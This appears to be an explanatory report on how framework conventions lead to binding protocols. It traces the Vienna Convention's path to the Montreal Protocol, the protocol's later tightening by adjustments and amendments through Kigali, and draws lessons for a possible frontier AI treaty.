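# Framework conventions and their protocols: when thin treaties lead to binding obligations, and what this means for frontier AI

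## What a framework convention is and what counts as a binding obligation

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions for dealing with a problem, and leaves specific obligations to later agreements, usually called protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty that binds only the states that agree to it. States have used this form mainly for environmental problems, including ozone depletion and climate change, but also for tobacco. The convention is legally binding from the start, so the open question is whether its members go on to accept specific duties.

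Some lawyers now propose a framework convention for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue that this may be the most workable form of treaty for AI. But they think it could be ineffective, as they believe many earlier framework conventions were, unless it contains strong obligations on at least some issues.

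### Aims, general duties and institutions

International law has no official definition of a framework convention. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out general rules for treaties, is older than the technique and, as Villalobos and Maas note, has no separate rules for it. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, found no fixed model in practice either, only some shared characteristics. The framework states the objectives, commits its members in broad terms and sets up a general system of governance. States negotiate the detailed rules and specific targets in other agreements, either afterwards or at the same time. She contrasts this with the "piecemeal" treaty, which regulates one part of a problem as it stands at the time and doesn't provide for further agreements.

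The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), which is separate from the 1969 treaty, contains all three kinds of clause. Its aim is to protect human health and the environment from changes in the ozone layer. Its general duty is that the parties "shall take appropriate measures" to that end. The text does not define an appropriate measure, and it names no chemical to cut, no quantity and no date. Other wording weakens the duty further. Each state acts according to its means and capabilities, and it has to control activities only "should it be found" that they have, or are likely to have, adverse effects. An annex lists chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases that later became the main target, but only as a subject for research.

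This duty is legally binding even though it is vague. Villalobos and Maas, following Matz-Lück, point out that broad commitments of this kind bind the members as soon as the convention enters into force.

The remaining clauses create institutions. The ozone convention set up a conference of the parties, the regular meeting at which members decide how the treaty develops, and a secretariat to support it. The conference reviews the science, decides how often members report, and can adopt amendments and protocols. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, shows why such institutions matter with two older conservation treaties, one for the Western Hemisphere (1940) and one for Africa (1968). Neither had institutions of its own or a flexible way to change its rules, and writers on the subject came to call such agreements "sleeping treaties".

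Some treaties leave only part of the detail to a protocol. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste (1989) already had detailed rules on transporting waste but left liability for a later protocol, a design that Villalobos and Maas call a hybrid. The definition of a framework convention in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022) also allows national legislation to supply the details instead of a protocol. So a framework convention without a protocol has not necessarily failed on its own terms, although its members may then owe each other very little that anyone could check.

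The word "protocol" also has several meanings in diplomacy, including a treaty that merely amends an older one. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* separately defines a protocol based on a framework treaty as an instrument with "specific substantive obligations" that implements the framework's general objectives.

### Why states negotiate twice

Governments often begin negotiating a framework convention before scientists understand the problem well. Gehring argues that even very complex rules could not cover everything that might happen later. His solution is what economists call an "incomplete contract", which deliberately leaves some matters for the parties to decide as they go. The parties need a standing body to make those decisions, which is why there is a conference of the parties.

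Political disagreement is at least as common a reason. The states that negotiated the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, most of them European, could not agree on meaningful emissions cuts. They agreed instead on institutions and on duties to cooperate, report and provide information, which gave them a forum for further negotiation.

A thin treaty should also be quicker to conclude. Gehring describes the step-by-step approach as a way to finish the first instruments quickly, and compares it with the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, where negotiators tied many separate issues into one large package and seriously risked failure. Matz-Lück is more cautious, noting that frameworks and protocols fall under the same law of treaties as any other agreement, so the form is not in itself easier to negotiate or more flexible.

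Supporters of the approach hope for more than convenience. Once a framework exists, its members meet regularly, look at new scientific findings together and face demands from other governments and from groups at home. Gehring thinks this puts permanent pressure on reluctant members.

The main worry is that joining a framework convention will take the place of adopting a protocol with actual limits. A government that has joined a convention can tell its voters that it has acted, and the pressure to accept a limit may then fade. The legal text does little to prevent this. Parties to the Vienna Convention must cooperate in formulating measures "with a view to the adoption of protocols", but the conference of the parties "may" adopt a protocol and is not required to. *From public health to international law*, an article on protocols for a tobacco convention, likewise describes adopting protocols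 as a "possibility". Scholars dispute whether starting with a thin treaty helps or hurts in the long run.

### One state's path to a protocol

Following one state through the whole sequence makes it easier to see where a state can stay out. This example uses an imaginary country, Norland, whose treaty has the same rules as the Vienna Convention. Other treaties use different numbers, but the order of events is much the same.

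Norland's foreign minister signs the convention, but this does not yet make Norland a member. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, a signature subject to ratification expresses a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process and obliges it to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Norland can stay at this stage for as long as it likes.

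Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound. Norland's government submits the treaty to its legislature and, if the legislature approves, deposits a ratification document with the UN Secretary-General. The time between signature and ratification lets states win approval at home and pass the laws they need. It also gives them their first real chance to back out, since the legislature can refuse.

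Even after ratifying, Norland is not bound by the treaty until enough other states have ratified it too. The Vienna Convention entered into force, meaning it began to bind the states that had ratified it, ninety days after the twentieth ratification. Any twenty states would do, whatever their size. Some treaties also require certain kinds of state to be among those that ratify, which can let a few important countries hold up the treaty for everybody.

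Now Norland has a seat and one vote at the conference of the parties, and it has to report on what it has done. Some years later, another member proposes a protocol with actual limits. The secretariat circulates the text at least six months before the meeting. Negotiators on environmental treaties rely mostly on consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects strongly enough to stop the decision. Norland can therefore use the talks to weaken the draft, even if it never intends to join.

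Suppose the conference adopts the protocol anyway, and Norland's delegate votes for it. Norland still has no new obligation. The protocol is a separate treaty that needs its own ratification, and it enters into force after eleven states have ratified it, unless its text provides otherwise. A state must belong to the convention to join the protocol, but Norland can remain a full member of the convention, attend every meeting and never accept the limits. It would have no say in how the protocol develops, because only the protocol's parties decide that.

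If Norland does ratify, it still has other ways to limit its obligations. One is to refuse an amendment, which is a formal change to a treaty. The parties try to agree on amendments by consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt one. An adopted amendment takes effect only among the parties that accept it, once two-thirds of the protocol's parties have done so. Norland can therefore accept the original limits without being bound by stricter ones.

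A change to an annex, by contrast, binds every party that does not object within six months, but the convention restricts annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. After four years, Norland can withdraw from the protocol with a year's notice. If it leaves the convention, it also leaves all the protocols.

States can remove some of these exits when they draft the treaty. The Barcelona Convention of 1976, which protects the Mediterranean, let a state ratify only if it accepted two substantive protocols at the same time. Gehring observes that later frameworks dropped this kind of condition and that states increasingly adopted the institutions first, without substantive obligations. Negotiators therefore chose the gap between adopting institutions and adopting obligations, usually because they could not agree on more.

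### What "binding" can mean

When people call a treaty binding, they may mean that it is law, that it requires something definite, or that somebody will enforce it. A treaty can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, sets out a scheme widely used in the study of international law and politics, which separates three components: obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is the legal form, so it is present whenever states have accepted a rule as law. Under the paper's definition, a rule is precise if it unambiguously fixes what states must, may or may not do. Delegation means giving authority to third parties, such as a court that settles disputes. It is close to enforcement but not the same, since states can also enforce a rule themselves, for instance by restricting trade.

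The ozone convention scores very unevenly on these. It is fully binding in legal form, and states may not make reservations, which are declarations exempting a state from part of a treaty. But its general duty has almost no precision. As for enforcement, two members in a dispute first negotiate and can then bring in a mediator. Arbitration or the International Court of Justice is compulsory only for states that have declared in advance that they accept it. Other states can use a conciliation commission, whose award is a recommendation that the parties must "consider in good faith".

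A commitment can also be precise without being binding. For example, a group of governments could declare, in a document with no legal force, that each will halve its output of some chemical by a certain year. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, stress that states and other actors often prefer less precision, weaker obligation or weaker delegation. A framework convention and its protocols are both law. A protocol can add precision, and sometimes enforcement, but it does not turn voluntary rules into binding ones.

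### The test for each case

Dividing legal duties into procedural and substantive ones helps show whether a protocol has added anything. A procedural duty requires a state to report, cooperate, prepare a plan or attend a review, but not to achieve any particular result. A substantive duty requires it to do or stop a specified thing, such as cutting production by half by a given date. The Vienna Convention's duty to report on measures taken is procedural, so a state that has done very little still complies with it by reporting this fully and on time.

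A duty to take "appropriate measures" is hard to classify because it concerns what a state does and not only what it reports. It doesn't specify any action, so it counts here as a general duty rather than a substantive one. A state that did nothing would probably still be in breach, but it would be hard to bring a case against any state that had done even a little.

The same test applies to every framework convention. The first question is whether a substantive duty followed at all. A new protocol does not count if it only adds more reporting. The second question is how long the duty took, counting from the adoption of the framework to the adoption of the agreement that contains the duty. The date of entry into force also matters, because ratification can take years even when adoption is quick.

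The next question is whether the duty later got stricter. First limits tend to reflect what reluctant governments could accept at the time, and a treaty that keeps them may soon be out of date. Strictness is also the easiest thing to misjudge from the text, because a limit can look strict and still require only what states would have done anyway.

The last part of the test is whether the duty bound the states whose conduct mattered most. The number of members is a poor guide to this. Gehring notes that meaningful cooperation usually has to include the major players but not everyone, and that a fairly small group can sometimes deal with a global problem, at least for a while. If one state makes half the world's supply of a harmful chemical and stays out of the protocol, that half remains uncontrolled even if 150 other states ratify.

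## How the Vienna Convention led to the Montreal Protocol in thirty months

States adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The protocol required its members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans, plastic foams and cleaning solvents. In 1985 the same governments had failed to agree on much weaker limits.

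### Limits and framework on the same table

Concern about CFCs dates from the mid-1970s, when the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that the gases rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1977 the governing council of UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, set up a committee to assess the science. Three years later the council recommended that governments significantly reduce their use of the two main CFCs, 11 and 12, and add no new production capacity. In 1981 it created a working group to draft a framework convention. According to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985), Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a draft to the group's first session in January 1982.

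The three Nordic countries also wanted controls on CFCs. They first proposed them as an annex to the convention, which later became a draft protocol. So states were already arguing about limits while they wrote the framework, and several wanted to adopt both at once.

The 1985 convention imposed only a general duty to take "appropriate measures" and a long list of procedural duties. Members had to cooperate on research into the atmosphere and into the effects of ultraviolet radiation on health, crops and fisheries. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) lists the information they were to exchange, including national laws, the cost of substitutes, and figures on CFC production, use and trade, which any later limit would need as a baseline.

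### Why the protocol failed in 1985

Negotiations on the draft protocol stalled mainly over the article that set the controls. The Toronto Group was on one side. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a college essay that draws on the book of the same name by the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, traces the group's position to a 1983 proposal by the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland to ban non-essential CFC sprays worldwide. By January 1985 the group was offering states four options: cut CFC use in aerosols by 80% over four years, ban all but essential aerosol uses, cut aerosol use by 70% and freeze production capacity, or cut total CFC use by 20%.

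The European Community proposed a single rule under which every state would cut aerosol use by 30% from its 1976 level and bar its industries from adding capacity to make CFCs 11 and 12.

Each side had proposed the controls that would burden it least. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* notes that the United States had ended the use of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, and its negotiator openly said that the four options would reward governments for past action. European factories were running at about 65% of capacity. The European Commission's *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) estimated that, if recent growth continued, the Community would not reach its own ceiling until about 2000.

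Each side also found the main flaw in the other's plan. The Commission pointed out that between 1976 and 1983 the main producers' sales for aerosols had fallen from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes, while their sales for all other uses had risen from 318,000 to 433,000. If those other uses grew by only 3% a year, total production would triple before 2030 even if aerosol use held steady. The US negotiator had already objected in January 1985 that the European ceiling was so high that irreparable damage might occur before it restrained anyone, and that freezing capacity would lock in existing producers' market shares.

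Some participants saw no reason to hurry. An observer for the European chemical industry presented calculations that put the threat far off even if CFC use grew significantly, and one government expert wanted to wait for more science. The working group sent both versions to the Vienna conference, which adopted the convention without a protocol.

### The resolution that kept the talks going

The conference adopted a separate resolution on CFCs. The resolution asked UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, to reconvene a working group on the protocol and called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls. It also authorised him to call a diplomatic conference, "if possible in 1987", to adopt the protocol. Until then, it urged states to control their CFC emissions as far as practicable.

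The resolution was not legally binding, and the Japanese delegation declared that even the decision to continue work on a protocol should wait for the next scientific assessment. But the resolution gave the talks a mandate and a target date, which the convention did not, and it let the work begin before the convention was in force.

Ratification of the Vienna Convention was slow. When the new working group first met in December 1986, 27 countries had signed the convention and only seven had ratified it, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). The convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after states adopted the Montreal Protocol. The conference of the parties, which is supposed to adopt protocols under the convention, had therefore not yet met, so a diplomatic conference open to all states adopted the protocol instead.

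The workshop took place in two parts in 1986. Participants first reviewed how much CFC the world produced and how governments regulated it, then compared possible controls against agreed criteria. The second part was held in Leesburg, Virginia, in September, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986). The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits Benedick with using the Leesburg meeting to persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real and that an international agreement was worth pursuing.

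### The ozone hole and what scientists knew

In January 1985 Tolba told the working group that historical data had not yet shown a significant fall in total ozone that anyone could attribute to human activity. His speech at the Vienna conference in March was titled *Facing a Distant Threat*. Two months later, *Nature* published measurements showing a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole.

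Later accounts tend to present this discovery as more conclusive than it was. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified US documents with commentary, describes the *Nature* report as a finding that CFCs were to blame. Scientists already suspected CFCs but had not established the cause when governments met in Montreal. The expedition that identified chlorine chemicals as the primary cause ended in October 1987, a month after the protocol, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone issue. A scientific panel did not announce ozone losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere until March 1988.

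The negotiators knew that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring and that CFC emissions were growing again. They also had models in which ozone might decline suddenly once chlorine passed a critical level. But they had no proof that CFCs had caused the hole, and no firm evidence of ozone loss over the places where most people live, so the preamble they adopted describes the limits as "precautionary measures".

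The hole still affected the talks. UNEP's deputy head opened the December 1986 session by describing it, and Argentina's delegate said the losses were occurring not very far from the tip of South America.

### Pressure inside the United States

American law gave the US government its own reason to want a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for not regulating CFCs further, and the case led to a timetable for the agency to decide on new rules. The National Security Archive's documents show that the State Department expected the courts to force American industry to make unilateral cuts if the talks failed. A treaty would also bind foreign competitors.

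Members of Congress also threatened to combine unilateral cuts with trade bans, according to the timeline in the University of Oregon's *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*. Such a ban would have given foreign producers and users a reason to prefer common rules to exclusion from the American market.

The US government was nevertheless divided. At the December 1986 session it had proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. Early the next year officials from several other departments, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, again questioned whether the science justified controls and opposed any second cut after the first 20%. In June 1987 Benedick warned a superior that a White House meeting had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions" over its position (Benedick 1987, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*).

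President Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers. Within about a week he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, including an automatic second cut. Benedick credited Secretary of State George Shultz for the decision, while the National Security Archive thinks that an economic analysis by the president's advisers must also have played a major role. It is unclear from the documents which mattered more, but they show that the United States, the largest advocate of strong limits, came close to reversing its position three months before the Montreal conference.

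### What DuPont changed its mind about

DuPont, which made between a fifth and a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long resisted regulation. By December 1986 it supported worldwide limits on production, according to *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986). A company spokesman cited recent scientific findings and the discovery of ozone loss over Antarctica.

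Evidence from the time only partly supports the common explanation that DuPont had substitutes ready and stood to gain from a ban on chlorofluorocarbons. In the *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues*, the company wrote that it could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years if it had the right incentives, which neither the market nor regulation had provided. It still had to finish toxicity tests and build factories, and customers would need new equipment. Greenpeace, which campaigned against DuPont, claims in its case study *Du Pont* that the company had suspended research on alternatives after Reagan took office.

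DuPont had also accepted much less than the protocol required. When governments adopted the Montreal limits, a company spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*) that there was no need for treaty-imposed cuts because there was "no imminent hazard". She said substitutes were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. The company didn't decide to phase out CFCs completely until March 1988, after the new evidence of ozone loss. Its shift in 1986 weakened industry's opposition to having a treaty at all, but it can't explain why governments agreed to a 50% cut.

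### From a production cap to a 50% cut

At the December 1986 session, the European Community proposed a production limit, possibly at 1986 levels, followed by further review. This was tighter than its 1985 offer because it would cap actual production instead of production capacity. The United States preferred to count "adjusted production", meaning production plus imports, minus exports and amounts destroyed. Canada proposed emission limits for each country, based mostly on national income.

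If the treaty limited only production, countries without CFC factories would depend on the existing producers, and one delegate warned of a monopoly. The final text limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption in nearly the same way as the American formula.

Governments became more willing to accept cuts over the following sessions. After informal talks in Brussels at the end of June 1987, Tolba himself put the figures into the draft that went to Montreal. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) contains the limits that governments adopted there, each set as a percentage of a state's own 1986 level.

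| Start of limit | Substances | Consumption | Production, including allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | Five CFCs | 100% | 110% |
| January 1992 | Three halons (fire-extinguishing gases) | 100% | 110% |
| July 1993 | Five CFCs | 80% | 90% |
| July 1998 | Five CFCs | 50% | 65% |

The protocol allowed the extra production only to supply developing countries and to let states concentrate manufacture in fewer plants. The 1989 and 1992 dates depended on when the protocol entered into force, while the other two dates were fixed in its text.

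The limits apply to the total for each group of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each chemical can destroy. A tonne of CFC-12 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8. A country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 would have a baseline of 140,000 weighted tonnes, and from mid-1998 it could use 70,000, in any mix. Governments could therefore start with the uses that were cheapest to replace.

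The last cut, from 80% to 50%, would take effect automatically unless members representing two-thirds of consumption voted to stop it by a two-thirds majority. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay all these limits by ten years. The protocol also restricted trade with non-members and allowed later meetings to tighten the limits.

Under the convention's default rule, any eleven ratifications would have brought the protocol into force. The negotiators kept that number but also required the ratifying states to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The protocol could not take effect before 1 January 1989 or before the convention itself was in force.

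The United States had sought a much higher threshold at Montreal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, its proposal would have given a potential veto to any country with at least 10% of world production, including Japan and the Soviet Union, which implies a threshold of about 90%. The proposal would have protected American companies from being bound while large competitors stayed out, but other governments and environmental groups feared it would delay the treaty indefinitely. The two-thirds rule kept some of that protection without letting one medium-sized producer hold up the treaty. The protocol entered into force on the earliest possible date.

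The protocol went well beyond anything proposed in 1985. The Community had then proposed a ceiling about 55% above its output at the time, and it now agreed to cut consumption to half its 1986 level. It was less clear whether that was enough to protect the ozone layer. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reported that Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, had earlier called for a 95% reduction but said in December 1987 that new research had convinced him a 50% cut would maintain ozone at current levels. Molina expected the case for much deeper cuts to get stronger soon.

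### Did the convention prepare the protocol?

The Montreal negotiations built on much of the work done for Vienna. Negotiators at the December 1986 session worked from a revised version of the draft left over from 1985. That draft's provisions for regular scientific review, annual reporting and technical assistance all have counterparts in the final protocol. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat, presided over both conferences and chaired the working group in between. Governments could spend the nine months before Montreal mostly on the limits because they had already worked through much of the rest.

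But the convention's legal duties cannot have contributed much, since they bound nobody until 1988. A forum was not enough by itself either. Governments had been meeting in one since 1982, and in 1985 they produced two incompatible proposals. Their positions changed after that because of the Antarctic measurements and the pressure on the US government from the courts and Congress, and the convention caused neither. The timing was also lucky, because if *Nature* had published the measurements five years later, the Vienna signatories might well have treated the convention as sufficient for the time being.

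Without the existing talks, these events might not have produced the same protocol. The most likely immediate result would have been unilateral American regulation, and Thomas thought that some countries would then see less need to join a treaty. Outside events probably explain why countries were willing to accept deep cuts, while the existing talks probably explain much of the speed. The first negotiation had taken more than three years to produce a treaty that set no limits, so starting again from nothing in 1986 would almost certainly not have produced a protocol by the end of 1987.

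However, most of this preparation came from the resolution and UNEP's staff, and very little came from the treaty text. Governments could have passed the same resolution in 1985 without adopting a convention, but they would then have had to negotiate the secretariat, voting rules and amendment procedures along with the limits.

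## How the Montreal Protocol tightened its own limits

In 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs by 50%. Before that cut took effect, the protocol's members met in London in June 1990 and replaced it with a complete phase-out by 2000. In November 1992, in Copenhagen, they moved the deadline up to 1996. Both decisions bound every member, and no legislature had to ratify them.

Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP during the negotiations, later called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* (2026). The 1987 text contained some of the provisions that made the strengthening possible. Members added the rest in the 1990s, partly because the original terms had failed to attract the largest developing countries.

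### Expert reviews at least every four years

Article 6 requires members to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Before each assessment, they convene expert panels. One covers the atmosphere, another covers the effects of ultraviolet radiation on health and the environment, and a third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), studies substitutes and their cost.

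The panels cannot change a limit, but their assessments are a formal part of the procedure for changing one. In the Marine Mammal Commission's copy of the London decisions, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the members act "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6". The timetable also brings the question of stricter limits back regularly, even if no government wants to raise it.

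In 1987 governments relied heavily on CFC manufacturers to tell them when substitutes would be ready. TEAP later recruited many of its experts from companies that used the chemicals, for example to clean electronics. These companies could report on alternatives that CFC producers had little reason to promote. But this also meant that businesses with money at stake helped to decide what counted as feasible.

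### Stricter limits without ratification

An adjustment is a stricter limit on a substance that the protocol already controls. Under Article 2(9), members receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting where they will consider it. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment "as a last resort" by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, according to the text that METI, Japan's economy ministry, publishes.

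The 1987 version also required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled substances, so a few large consumers could have blocked any vote. The London Amendment, whose text the Ozone Secretariat publishes, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other members. Either group can now block an adjustment, but a few large consumers no longer can.

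Once members adopt an adjustment, it binds all of them. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule in Article 2(9)(d) that an adjustment enters into force six months after the depositary (the UN official who keeps the treaty) circulates it, unless the decision adopting it provides otherwise.

This removes the opt-out that mattered most to Norland, the imaginary country from the Vienna Convention example. Norland could refuse an amendment or object to a changed annex, but it can't do either with an adjustment. If the other members outvote it, it must comply or leave the protocol. In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus, so reluctant governments have still had considerable influence over the figures. But they negotiate knowing that they could be outvoted and bound by the result.

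An adjustment can be very short. In 1995 members tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), CFC substitutes that do less damage to ozone. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that they did this by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight". The number is the percentage of a country's 1989 CFC consumption that counts towards its HCFC allowance. For a country that consumed 140,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989, the change cut that part of the allowance from 4,340 tonnes to 3,920.

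### One country's CFC limit from 1987 to 1996

For the industrialised country in the earlier example, which had a 1986 baseline of 140,000 weighted tonnes, the consumption limit for the five original CFCs changed as follows.

| Decision | Limit as a share of 1986 consumption | The country's yearly limit, in weighted tonnes | Did it need the country's ratification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 protocol | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 140,000, then 112,000, then 70,000 | Yes |
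| 1990 London adjustments | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 70,000, then 21,000, then zero | No |
| 1992 Copenhagen adjustments | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | 35,000, then zero | No |

The country ratified a treaty whose 50% limit would have let it use 70,000 tonnes a year indefinitely. Within about five years of the Montreal conference, it faced a ban that would start two and a half years before that limit was due to apply.

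These changes also took effect quickly. The London adjustments, adopted on 29 June 1990, entered into force on 7 March 1991. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* says the Copenhagen adjustments entered into force on 22 September 1993, about three months before the first of the new limits applied. If each country's legislature had needed to vote, many countries would probably have missed that date.

In London, members also extended controls to other CFCs, to the solvent methyl chloroform and to carbon tetrachloride, a chemical used to make CFCs. The protocol had not covered these substances before, so members had to adopt an amendment, which each country was free to refuse. A country that refused it would still have had to stop using the five original CFCs, but would have had no limit on the newly added substances.

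### New substances needed amendments

Under Article 2(10), decisions on new substances must follow the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure, which requires separate ratification. The London Amendment entered into force in August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustments adopted at the same meeting did, and many members were still not party to it.

Members have adopted five amendments.

| Amendment | Main additions | Entry into force |
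|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, a fund for developing countries | 1992 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons, the pesticide methyl bromide | 1994 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports, a ban on methyl bromide imports from non-members | 1999 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane, limits on HCFC production | 2002 |
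| Kigali, 2016 | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | 2019 |

At the 1997 meeting, members used both adjustment and amendment. In its notice, the United Nations announced that the adjustments would enter into force in six months and dealt with the amendment separately. The import ban was in the amendment because it was a new rule, and adjustments could only change existing limits.

The need for fresh consent was a weakness because industry kept moving to substances the protocol did not yet cover. Many users replaced CFCs with HCFCs, then HCFCs with HFCs. Once the protocol covered a substance, though, members could tighten its limits by adjustment. In 2007 they cut the industrialised countries' HCFC limit for 2010 from 35% of the baseline to 25%, and brought forward the phase-out in developing countries by about ten years.

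### Trade with countries outside the protocol

Article 4 restricts trade with non-members. The 1987 text required each member to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. It also provided for later restrictions on products containing those substances, such as refrigerators.

The original rules on exports were less direct. A country normally subtracts its CFC exports when calculating the consumption that counts against its limit. Companies could still sell to non-members, but from 1993 their governments could not subtract those sales. The London Amendment then replaced this rule with an export ban.

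A state could avoid the restrictions without joining if it supplied data to prove it was meeting the limits and the members found that it was. The restrictions were therefore aimed at countries that rejected the limits, whatever their formal status. In London, the members also extended the restrictions to states that do not accept amendments. When trading a substance, members treat any state that has not accepted the controls on it as an outsider, so a government that ratifies the protocol but refuses an amendment can lose access to part of the market.

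These rules made it costly to stay out, which gave governments a reason to join that had nothing to do with ozone. The protocol now has 198 parties, and WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* describes it as one of the rare treaties with universal ratification. It is hard to tell how much the trade rules contributed to this, because developing countries were also offered money from 1990.

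### More time and money for developing countries

Article 5 gave developing countries with low CFC use a ten-year delay, so members had to tighten a separate schedule for them, and eventually set their phase-out for 2010. Until then, factories in industrialised countries could keep producing CFCs for them within shrinking limits. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in a version that includes later changes, sets these limits at 80% of the 1995 to 1997 average from 2003, 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007 and zero from 2010.

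Extra time was not enough for China and India, whose CFC use was small but likely to grow fast. Article 10 of the 1987 protocol offered only technical assistance. In London, members rewrote it to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra costs that developing countries face in meeting the limits. A committee with an equal number of members from each group approves the spending. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

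Governments negotiate the Fund's size every three years. Members gave it a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). TEAP estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

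That is little more than half of TEAP's lowest figure, but the Ozone Secretariat describes the package as "adequate". *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, says the United States had argued a year earlier that the previous amount was too high and that the committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. The large sum left over partly supports this argument. But slow spending could also mean that projects were late, in which case the costs will come later. TEAP's estimate for 2030 to 2032 is still $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion.

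### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Their use grew largely because companies needed replacements for the chemicals the protocol was phasing out. In October 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to add HFCs to the protocol's list of controlled substances.

Most industrialised countries had to start reducing HFC consumption in 2019 and must cut it by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze theirs in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. India and several other countries, many of them very hot, start in 2028 and have until 2047. The amendment doesn't require any country to stop using HFCs completely.

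China accepted the amendment in June 2021, and the United States ratified it in October 2022. Congress had already passed a law in 2020 requiring a similar reduction, so the limits may have added little to what the United States had already decided to do, although ratification makes the policy harder to abandon.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/21* (2024) recorded 160 ratifications of the amendment in November 2024, and its *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 a year later. Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify in August 2026, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026), leaving 24 of the protocol's 198 parties outside the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat had urged universal ratification by the amendment's tenth anniversary in October 2026, but governments missed this target. Trade restrictions on HFCs for countries that have not ratified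 do not start until 2033.

Estimates differ on how much warming the Kigali Amendment will avoid. The UN's 2018 scientific assessment projected 0.2 to 0.4°C by 2100. In 2026, the head of UNEP put the figure at up to 0.6°C, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026). Higher estimates, of about 1°C, also count the warming avoided through more efficient cooling equipment, which the HFC limits do not require.

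### What the limits leave out

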